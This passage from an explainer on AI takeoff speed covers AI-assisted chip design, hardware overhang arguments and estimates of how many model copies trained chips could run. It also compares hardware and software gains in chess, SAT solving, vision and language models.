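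In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older techniques often matched or beat it. One was simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had given it far too little computing power. The original comparison used confidential TPU designs, so outsiders couldn't repeat it exactly.

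The dispute matters more for the paper's standing than for takeoff speed. Google has used AlphaChip in several TPU generations, and for the sixth it reported wires about 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts. If Google's account is right, AlphaChip is useful for one stage of design. But cutting weeks from layout would only modestly shorten a cycle of about two years.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, works on the code that describes a chip. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. DeepMind acknowledged in its paper that conventional design software had independently caught the same improvement at a later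 stage of the design process.

OpenAI has made a larger claim with less detail. In October 2025 its president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had greatly reduced the area of parts of a chip it was designing with Broadcom. He added that human experts would have found the same improvements, though some might have taken another month. None of these three cases includes a measurement of how much sooner a finished chip went on sale.

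### The chip-technology and chip-production loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. In the *software loop*, AI finds better algorithms. In the *chip-technology loop*, it designs better chips, which run more or better AI. In the *chip-production loop*, AI and robots build more factories and make more chips.

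According to the paper, the software loop will probably start first because its delays are the shortest. If it stalls, the chip-technology loop could still accelerate progress, and chip production could add to this later. The paper argues that each loop might be strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, and that the hardware loops could become very fast after a slow start.

With current methods, the chip-technology loop would take at least six months to complete one cycle, even if AI designed a perfect chip instantly. Installing the chips in data centres would take more time. New designs would spread quite quickly if sales were still growing fast. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 70% of the computing power sold from 2023 to 2025 was sold in 2025, so most of the stock was no more than a year old. If sales were flat, a better chip would take years to replace the older ones.

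The chip industry needs more and more research to keep improving chips, and the same applies to this loop. AI could do the extra research, but the loop would speed up only if the amount of AI research grew faster than the difficulty of improving chips.

The chip-production loop has a longer delay because a new factory takes three to five years to reach mass production. AI-controlled robots might eventually build a factory much faster, but someone would first have to make the robots. AI could help sooner by raising output at existing factories. Engineers already do some of this. For example, TechSoda reports that TSMC is converting older equipment to its 3-nanometre process.

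Computing power would keep growing after human-level AI arrived despite these delays, because companies would have ordered chips and begun building factories and data centres years earlier. If sales were still doubling every nine months, they would grow by nearly 60% in the six months before the first AI-designed chips could leave the factory.

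## Computing power already built when human-level software arrives

If the first human-level program needs only a small part of the computing power already installed when it is finished, its owner could run many copies at once. Writers on takeoff call the surplus computing power a *hardware overhang*. A large enough overhang could make a takeoff fast even if chips stopped improving.

The size of the overhang depends on whether the hardware or the software is ready last. Suppose that in 2030 the largest AI project can afford just enough computing power for one human-level mind, and that this amount doubles every two years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project has one artificial researcher that year and two in 2032. If the software takes until 2050, the project starts with 1,024 artificial researchers. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the opposite case, in which the software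 is ready before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is expensive and stays rare.

People use the term "compute overhang" loosely. The forum post *Taboo compute overhang* reports an informal poll of the writer's friends, in which the most common definition was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post objects that the important quantities are how much compute a developer is using and how much more it could use if it wanted to, rather than what perfect methods could do with today's chips.

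### Early and gradual, or late and abrupt

The best-known argument about overhangs comes from Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). The paper begins with a forecast from Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. They expected computers more powerful than the brain to become cheap within several decades and researchers to probably write human-level software within two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

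Sandberg summarised their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He found the hardware forecast plausible but doubted that software would follow as readily. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. One explanation is that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must finish before they can plan the next ones. If so, ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten years.

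Shulman and Sandberg did not try to settle whether hardware or software was the real obstacle. They worked out what each view implies:

- If hardware is the obstacle, human-level AI arrives as soon as a project can afford a big enough computer. The first system takes up nearly all of that computer, leaving little room for copies, and the intelligence explosion can at first go no faster than hardware grows.
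- If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, they can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions, and the explosion can be sudden.

An early singularity would therefore be slower than a late one. It would also be more predictable, because people can follow hardware trends but can't forecast insights. Sandberg added that it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

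Human-level software that arrives late would not necessarily cause an abrupt takeoff. If software improved gradually, people could find uses for programs a little below human level and run them on the spare machines. Human-level software would then replace programs that were nearly as good. The takeoff would be abrupt only if a final insight turned a program of little use into a human-level one.

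Sandberg thought a sudden, late singularity would be the more dangerous kind, because societies would be unprepared and developers would be tempted to neglect safety in order to be first. Slowing Moore's law would shrink the overhang, but he doubted anyone would want to do it.

### More minds or faster minds

Other writers from the same period disagreed more about what an overhang would provide than about whether one was possible. Salamon (2011) emphasised that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may already be able to run an AI far faster than a human thinks. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) put more weight on copying, because the first AI would take years of research but each additional one would need only a computer to run on.

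In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) expected AIs to quickly outnumber people and to think perhaps thousands or millions of times faster. Like Shulman and Sandberg, they assumed that the software would be very difficult to write, but they didn't describe the gradual alternative. Running more AIs also leaves fewer chips for running each one faster. A cluster that can run a million copies at human speed might run 100,000 at ten times that speed, but it usually can't run a single mind a million times faster, because part of each mind's work has to happen in sequence.

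*Superintelligence 6* summarises two other sources of quick gains from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: a surge in demand from AI could raise chip prices and so speed up production, and a new AI could become much better by reading the whole internet. The second gain is now largely unavailable, because developers already train language models on a large part of the internet long before the models reach human level.

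### How many copies the training chips could run

Today's AI offers a more direct way to estimate an overhang, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. When training ends, the same chips can run the model.

Take a hypothetical cluster that spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It delivers

5 × 10²⁶ / 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

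Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the finished model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and each copy produces ten tokens a second, slightly faster than the usual estimate for human thought. One copy then needs 4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and the number of copies is

5.8 × 10¹⁹ / 4 × 10¹² ≈ 14 million

This estimate assumes the chips work as efficiently as they did in training. They usually don't, because a chip producing text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of their training efficiency, the cluster could run 1.4 million copies.

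These inputs are realistic for recent models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, needed 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and that chips running models achieved 5% to 30% of their theoretical maximum. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also estimated that the chips used for training could run millions of copies. In March 2025, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimated that the number would probably be hundreds of thousands, rising to many millions within a few years.

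The older method, which divides the cluster's computing power by that of a brain, gives much smaller numbers. Epoch AI's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain would allow only 58,000 minds on the example cluster, even at full efficiency, and Bostrom's 10¹⁷ would allow 580. But this method assumes that a program needs as much computation as a brain, and the model in the example uses 1/250 of Epoch AI's figure. Nobody knows whether a model that uses so little computation could be human-level.

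### How reasoning reduces the number

A copy that produces words at human speed may still take longer than a person to finish a task. Current models solve hard problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, most of which the user never sees. As agents, they also write code, run it, read the errors and try again. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour.

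At a tenth of full efficiency, the example cluster produces about 1.25 trillion tokens a day. The table shows how many people's work this output would replace, depending on how many tokens the model needs to match one person's eight-hour working day. The first three rows use Epoch AI's figures, and the last assumes a hundred times more reasoning than the third.

| Basis | Tokens per human working day | Equivalent workers |
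|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 5.2 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, low figure | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| GPT-5 on software tasks, high figure | 8 million | 160,000 |
| A hundred times more reasoning | 800 million | 1,600 |

The figure in the first row exceeds 1.4 million because copies work around the clock. Epoch AI applied the same method to the chips that OpenAI used for running models and estimated about seven million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. It counted only tasks that the models could already do.

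The last row may be the most relevant to the first human-level systems. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, pointed out that developers can improve results by training a larger model or by letting a model reason for longer. If they reach human level by using 100 times as much computation per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks on the first day. Forethought gives a more extreme example, in which an AI needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

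Longer reasoning also costs more. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 can do for $1 to $10. A hundredfold increase in reasoning would raise the AI's cost to between $100 and $1,000, at least as much as the engineer's. Ord thinks human-level AI may be more expensive than human labour for a period, which would give researchers time to study it and governments time to see it demonstrated before it transformed the economy.

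That period might be short. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, a system that cost a hundred times too much would become affordable in about 22 months. This assumes that the price would fall just as fast for much harder work. Part of the fall also comes from cheaper hardware rather than better software.

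### Whether any computing power is left over

One objection is that developers don't leave useful chips idle. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on building hardware for particular AI models, notes that companies have trained larger models as soon as they could afford to, and that people have generally made full use of new computing hardware. Recent spending fits this pattern. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

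A successful developer could gain only a limited amount of computing power by taking over chips from others. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in late 2025, and the world total was a little over 15 million. Acquiring every AI chip in the world would therefore have increased OpenAI's computing power only about 14-fold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that only about a tenth of the world's total could realistically move to AI training. Adding that tenth would have somewhat more than doubled OpenAI's supply, which ordinary growth in chip sales does in about a year.

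There could even be a shortage of computing power when human-level software arrives. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models two scenarios, one in which the infrastructure available at that point supports eight times the compute needed and one in which it supports only three-quarters. In the first, hardware stays ahead of software through to superintelligence. In the second, the shortage delays both human-level AI and superintelligence. The paper assumes these ratios rather than estimating them.

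The objection applies to a large stock of idle chips, but not to the chips freed when training ends. A cluster may be fully occupied training a model and then available to run it the next day. A comment on AI Impacts' blog notes that a single training run can therefore create a capability nobody had before, and anyone with the finished model can run many copies of it. To run them, the developer has to delay training its next model or take chips away from paying customers.

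### Whether a million copies are worth a million researchers

Even a million working copies of a model might not do the work of a million researchers. A second research team that makes the same discovery as the first doesn't double progress the way a second factory doubles output. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that progress depends on both the number of researchers and how well research can be divided into different useful tasks. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases and mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

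Shulman and Sandberg's explanation for why software would arrive late weakens their argument that the takeoff would then be abrupt. They said that AI research happens largely in sequence and doesn't go much faster with more people. If so, it won't go much faster with more copies of an AI either, and faster copies would still have to wait for experiments. The overhang could flood the economy with artificial workers while speeding up AI research much less.

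Trammell replies that AI researchers may be much easier to organise than people. New copies don't need years of training, and all can share code and experimental records. Developers might also learn to make copies that think more differently from one another than human colleagues do. He expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, followed by a new limit that further research would have to raise. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to see when extra agents start repeating each other's work. Until somebody runs such tests, the number of copies is only an upper limit on how much research they could do.

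### A surplus that runs out

An overhang also provides only one jump in the number of copies. Once copies fill the available chips, their number can grow only as fast as people install more chips or make the software more efficient. A 14-fold increase is a little under four doublings, or about three years of growth at the recent rate of one doubling every nine months. The jump would save those three years but would not by itself speed up later growth.

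The hardware overhang could sustain acceleration indirectly if the AI copies running on it improved AI software. Halving the computation each copy needs would let the same chips run twice as many copies, just as a better chess program can play more strongly on an old computer. The overhang would then provide the computing power for the first large group of AI researchers, and continued acceleration would depend on how quickly software improvements became harder to find.

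Today's AI looks more like Shulman and Sandberg's early, gradual case than their late, abrupt one. Developers buy chips nearly as fast as the industry can make them, and models below human level already keep those chips busy. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of takeoff similarly assumes that enough effective compute will produce human-level AI. But Shulman and Sandberg expected the first human-level system to take up almost all of the largest affordable computer. Today, training a model requires that much computing power, but running it does not. The first human-level model could therefore start with a few thousand to several million workers, depending mainly on how long it has to think.

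## What makes an older system obsolete, a faster machine or a better program

A system can be obsolete because something newer does the job better or because it is no longer worth running, and the two don't always happen together. A chess program from 2013 would lose badly to today's best, but running on an ordinary laptop it still beats any human. A chip from 2017 does arithmetic as fast as it did when new, but its owner may prefer to use the electricity for a newer one.

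### Swapping programs and machines

When a new system outperforms an old one, it usually has both a better program and a faster machine. The cleanest way to separate their effects is to run the new program on the old machine and the old program on the new machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) described such an experiment for chess and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who carried it out convincingly. He wanted to know how easily software improves, and therefore how much a large increase in software research might achieve.

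Christiano's design has two matches. In the first, the old program runs on the computer it was written for, and the tester measures how little computation the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the tester measures how much computation the old program needs to keep up. The answers can differ widely. In his invented example, the new program needs only 1% of the old machine's computing power, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's. Software has improved 100-fold by the first match and 10,000-fold by the second.

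The two figures differ because programmers write for the computers they have, and some methods are useful only on fast ones. Improvements of this kind could run out if computers stopped getting faster, which would weaken a takeoff driven by software alone.

### Chess

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points in their games, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2850 when he lost in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

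*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated how well a modern chess program would have played on older computers. Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional programs, had a rating of about 3400 on a modern PC. Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine, and its play fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, roughly the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a 1994 desktop processor. With modern software, an ordinary PC could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimated that the software advantage was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

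Hippke never ran Stockfish on a real 486 in this experiment and gave it the same amount of memory throughout, which may be more than an old PC had. The advantage also shrank on even slower machines, where no program can do much.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports the opposite swap. Rebel 6, an old program that could still run on a modern computer, lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so the experiment could not measure how far behind it was. Hippke then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, a software gain of five doublings. Good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster, a gain of three doublings.

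Hippke credited hardware with 30% to 50% of the progress, because an eightfold increase in computation added 189 points to the old version and the two versions were 379 to 631 points apart. But those gaps appear to compare the versions on equal hardware. If so, the 189 points should be added to the gap, and hardware's share is only a quarter to a third. The games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less.

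The newer Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network that its developers trained beforehand, so some of the "software" gain comes from the computation used in training. This effect is larger in the board game Go, where a trained network running on a single processor core can beat older programs running on whole clusters.

A small chess match in 2014 had given similar evidence. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) matched a new program on a smartphone against a leading program from 2006 on a PC about 50 times as fast. The phone won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, the 2006 program may not have made full use of a modern processor, and the website that published the match also sold Komodo. Still, if programs had barely improved, the PC's speed should have given it a decisive advantage.

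Other comparisons favour hardware. The chess programmer Bob Hyatt attributed about 360 points of improvement in computer chess to software and 800 to hardware, according to *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014). Tom Adamczewski's analysis, summarised in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), also found hardware roughly twice as important as software over the history of computer chess.

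These results can all be right, because how much a faster computer helps depends on how fast the old one was. Hippke found that doubling the computation adds about 300 points on a very slow machine but only about 30 after ten more doublings. Faster hardware therefore improved early programs far more than it improves recent ones.

Whether hardware or software looks more important also depends on the level of play. On Hippke's measurements, modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's spending on computation. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's spending by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important at that level. But a 1995 program would have needed more computation than anyone could supply to play as well as the programs of 2015, so software looks more important at the later level.

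### Exponential inputs and linear ratings

In a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. Over more than 30 years, computing capacity and the efficiency of chess algorithms had grown exponentially, but the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines worked like chess.

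In Felten's model, the speed at which a machine improves its own design depends on the logarithm of its intelligence. Raising its intelligence from a thousand to a million times the starting level would only double the speed of improvement. Intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion. Felten didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible based on what he knew about the effect of extra computation on hard problems.

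The chess record shows that fast-growing inputs can produce steady gains on a scale people care about. But the gains look linear partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten, so the odds of a program that gains 50 points a year grow exponentially against a fixed opponent, increasing tenfold every eight years.

Elo is also the wrong measure for a software feedback loop, which depends on how much computation a given level of ability requires. Stockfish's 32-fold gain over eight years means that this requirement halved every 19 months, which is exponential too. A rating graph can't show whether each halving took more research than the one before.

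### Other computing problems

Chess might be unusual, so Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked for similar evidence in other fields. In those she examined, better algorithms had generally contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Most of the improvement came in small steps that added up to a fairly smooth curve.

Hardware accounted for about half of the progress in chess, Go and physics simulations, though the chess estimates were very noisy. Records for factoring large numbers had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but Grace could not tell how much of this came from hardware. In mixed integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, some programs had doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which check whether any combination of true and false values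 makes a logical formula true, had improved by only 5% to 15% a year in competitions. Accuracy gains in machine learning had been shrinking, apart from some recent progress in vision.

The physics and integer-programming examples probably exaggerate software progress, because they drew attention by improving quickly. AI Impacts also warns that the findings do not cover developments after 2013, so they leave out nearly all of modern machine learning.

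In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran recent SAT-solving programs on a 1999 Pentium III and old ones on a 2019 server. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| Problems solved | Three old programs (1996–2003) | Three new programs (2016–2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 37–73 | 77–106 |
| 2019 computer | 71–93 | 188–195 |

On average, the old programs solved 53 problems on the old computer. The new computer alone raised this to 80, and the new programs alone raised it slightly more, to 94. The new programs on the new computer solved 191. About half of the total gain therefore required both improvements. This may be partly because the new programs were adapted to faster machines, and partly because many of the problems were too hard for either improvement alone.

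Erdil and Besiroglu describe a similar test by Thorsten Koch and colleagues, who ran old and new optimisation programs on old and new computers. Over about two decades, hardware became 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about ninefold for linear programming and 50-fold for mixed-integer linear programming. A broader survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson covered 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It found that about half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while the rest typically matched or beat Moore's law, at least on problems of moderate size. Software progress is therefore much less even than hardware progress, since new chips help every program that can use them.

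### Image recognition

AI researchers have measured efficiency longest in image recognition, mostly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained 15 models newer than AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, to see how much computation each needed to match its accuracy. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have reduced the cost only 11-fold over the same period.

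This resembles Christiano's first match because it tests new methods at an old level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu objected that the result depends heavily on the level chosen. In their own model, the computation needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but every three weeks for 88%. Early methods might never reach 88% with any realistic amount of computation, so almost any later method looks like a vast improvement at that level.

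"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" fitted an equation to the published results of many models, relating accuracy to computation, the number of training images and the year. It estimated that better methods halve the computation needed to reach a given accuracy every nine months, an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% range for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, equivalent to an improvement of between 8-fold and 1.4-fold a year. The equation assumes a constant rate, so it can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Researchers now use much the same method to estimate progress in training language models.

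Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, computation and data each contributed to particular advances. The share credited to each depends on the order in which the changes are made, so the two researchers averaged the results over every possible order, a technique known as the Shapley value. Algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network from 2015, and computation for 35%. From ResNeXt-101, a slightly later network, to ViT-e, a very large one from 2022, algorithms accounted for 30%, computation for 42% and extra data for 28%. Algorithms contributed a larger share in the earlier period, before developers began spending heavily on training.

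Some neural network designs are also adapted to bigger machines. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by more than half without using more data or computation. But a miniature version of a modern architecture, the vision transformer, performed poorly when limited to the same computation as the 1989 network.

### The price of a fixed score

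For people who use AI, the practical measure of efficiency is the cost of a given result. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. Some earlier estimates found much faster falls, up to 1,000-fold, but they used the price per token. The paper used the price of the whole test, which also depends on how many tokens a model needs.

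They then separated the causes of the fall in prices. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes it in full, so anyone can run it, and competition should keep its price close to the cost of computation. If prices fall faster for all models than for open-weight ones, shrinking profit margins probably explain the difference. Dividing the open-weight trend by the fall in hardware costs gives the contribution of better algorithms. The three factors in each row of the table multiply to give the total.

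| Test | Total yearly fall in price | Smaller margins | Cheaper hardware | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× | 1.15× | 1.43× | 3.2× |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 2.5× | 1.43× | 3.3× |

Algorithms account for about 70% of the fall in price on the science test and about half on the mathematics test, counted in halvings of the price. Hardware accounts for 21% and 15%, respectively. These hardware shares are probably a little high, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fell 30% a year, while the title of the analysis they cite refers to a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is only a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this would raise the algorithmic factor for the science test from 3.2 to about 3.5.

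Other uncertainties are larger. The 90% range for the 3.2 figure is 1.5 to 6.8, and the estimate includes only the models that offered the best value. When the sample includes every open-weight model, the measured algorithmic progress on the science test disappears. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as faster answers. Tadepalli, who relies on the 3.2 figure for his model, notes that estimates of efficiency progress from different sources vary by a factor of ten.

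"Better algorithms" here means everything except margins and hardware. It includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model is cheap to run partly because someone has already paid to train the large one, much as Stockfish benefits from a network trained beforehand. If a developer stopped training large models, its small ones might improve more slowly.

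Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Holding the price constant roughly halved the rate of improvement among the best-value models on the science test, but spending mattered much less on the other two.

### How long models and chips stay in service

A small new model can replace a large old one within months. In October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that it said matched the coding performance of Claude Sonnet 4 at a third of the price and more than twice the speed. Sonnet 4 had been among the leading coding models five months earlier. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, five months of hardware progress would have cut the price by about 14%, so most of the price difference must come from the model itself or from Anthropic's pricing.

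A model can stop being worth running soon after a better one appears. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after its release, although the chips that ran it could also run its successors.

Chips last much longer. Microsoft's cloud service retired its machines with Nvidia's 2014 K80 chip in 2023 and those with the 2017 V100 in 2025. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully in use. Around the same time, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that its A100s, a 2020 design, were fully booked and that it had rented out a batch of H100s again for about 95% of the original price.

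Companies that own many chips have an incentive to report long working lives for them, because spreading the purchase cost over more years raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that two to three years was more realistic. That year, Amazon shortened the accounting period for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Current demand may also make old chips look more useful than they otherwise would, since owners can find customers for almost any chip during a shortage.

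An outperformed chip can stay profitable because its owner has already paid for it. Suppose an old chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip rents for a dollar an hour, electricity takes 8% of the income. Even if the rent fell by more than half, running the chip would still make sense. Better software also helps, because an old chip that can run a more efficient model does more useful work for the same electricity.

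If a data centre has no spare electricity, its owner may have good reason to scrap A100s that would still earn money elsewhere. A B200 could do three times as much work with the same power.

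## How much language-model progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

In chess, researchers can easily separate the effects of software and hardware by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. The same test for large language models would mean repeating training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, often with methods the developer never published. Researchers therefore estimate the contribution of algorithms indirectly, from the results of existing models.

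### Crediting the remainder to algorithms

The usual method starts with a *scaling law*, an equation that predicts a model's performance from the compute used to train it. When a newer model does better than the equation predicts, researchers credit the difference to algorithms. If a 2023 model needs a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods would have needed for the same score, algorithms improved about 2.2-fold a year.

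Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure technological progress. Economists calculate how much an economy should have grown from its additional workers and machines, then attribute the rest to technology. In both cases, the remainder includes everything the equation leaves out, which for language models means cleaner training data and errors in the compute estimates as well as better methods.

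Developers also tended to adopt new methods and bigger computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the equation slightly understates how much compute helps, the difference looks like algorithmic progress, and it grows every year as compute does.

### A halving every eight months

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the method Erdil and Besiroglu had used for image recognition. Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one from newspapers. For 231 models, they could find the size, the amount of training data, the date and the score. The score measures how well a model predicts the next token, and the prediction error is called the *loss*.

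Their starting point was a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. The equation has no term for better methods, so Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

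effective N = N × e^(g × years since the base year)

They did the same for D, with a separate growth rate. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the growth rate of effective compute from algorithms is the sum of the two rates.

They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. Their preferred version implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Later papers often round the 2.7 up to 3.

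Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute, which combines the two gains, grew about 22-billion-fold. Measured in doublings, 58% of that growth came from physical compute and 42% from algorithms.

But the 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a yearly rate over the whole period, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn against concluding that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a huge one. They also found that algorithms mattered less when they compared particular models. Using the same averaging technique as Erdil and Besiroglu, they credited compute, including larger models and more data, with 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction. Algorithms accounted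 for about 19% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and only about 7% from a 2018 model to GPT-3.

Algorithms' recent share is low partly because developers increased compute especially fast around 2018 and 2019. Algorithmic progress showed no clear sign of slowing. The share can therefore shrink simply because spending on compute accelerates.

### Why later estimates disagree

The 2.7-fold estimate covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out *post-training*, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems. Most later estimates include both.

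*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the growth of METR's time horizon. Cunningham and colleagues cite its estimate of algorithmic progress as about 3.5-fold a year for all stages of training. Tadepalli reports the 95% range as about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models on one scale. They then needed to know how far compute alone raises a model's score. To find out, they looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods and data. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute (an increase of about 2.7-fold). Among leading models, better algorithms raised the score by about 0.297 a year. The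 equivalent saving in compute is

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6-fold a year

This calculation is very sensitive to its denominator. If compute helps less than researchers think, algorithms must account for more of the observed scores. The first two LLaMA generations give estimates of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but LLaMA 3.1 gives 20-fold. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Each generation has four models, so the central estimate depends on how much compute helped twelve models from one company.

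Two other estimates are higher still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a February 2026 article by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that puts progress across all stages of training at about 10-fold a year. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimated what it called *catch-up* progress at 16- to 60-fold. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls after a model first reaches it.

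| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages of training | 3.5× (2–37×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16–60× |

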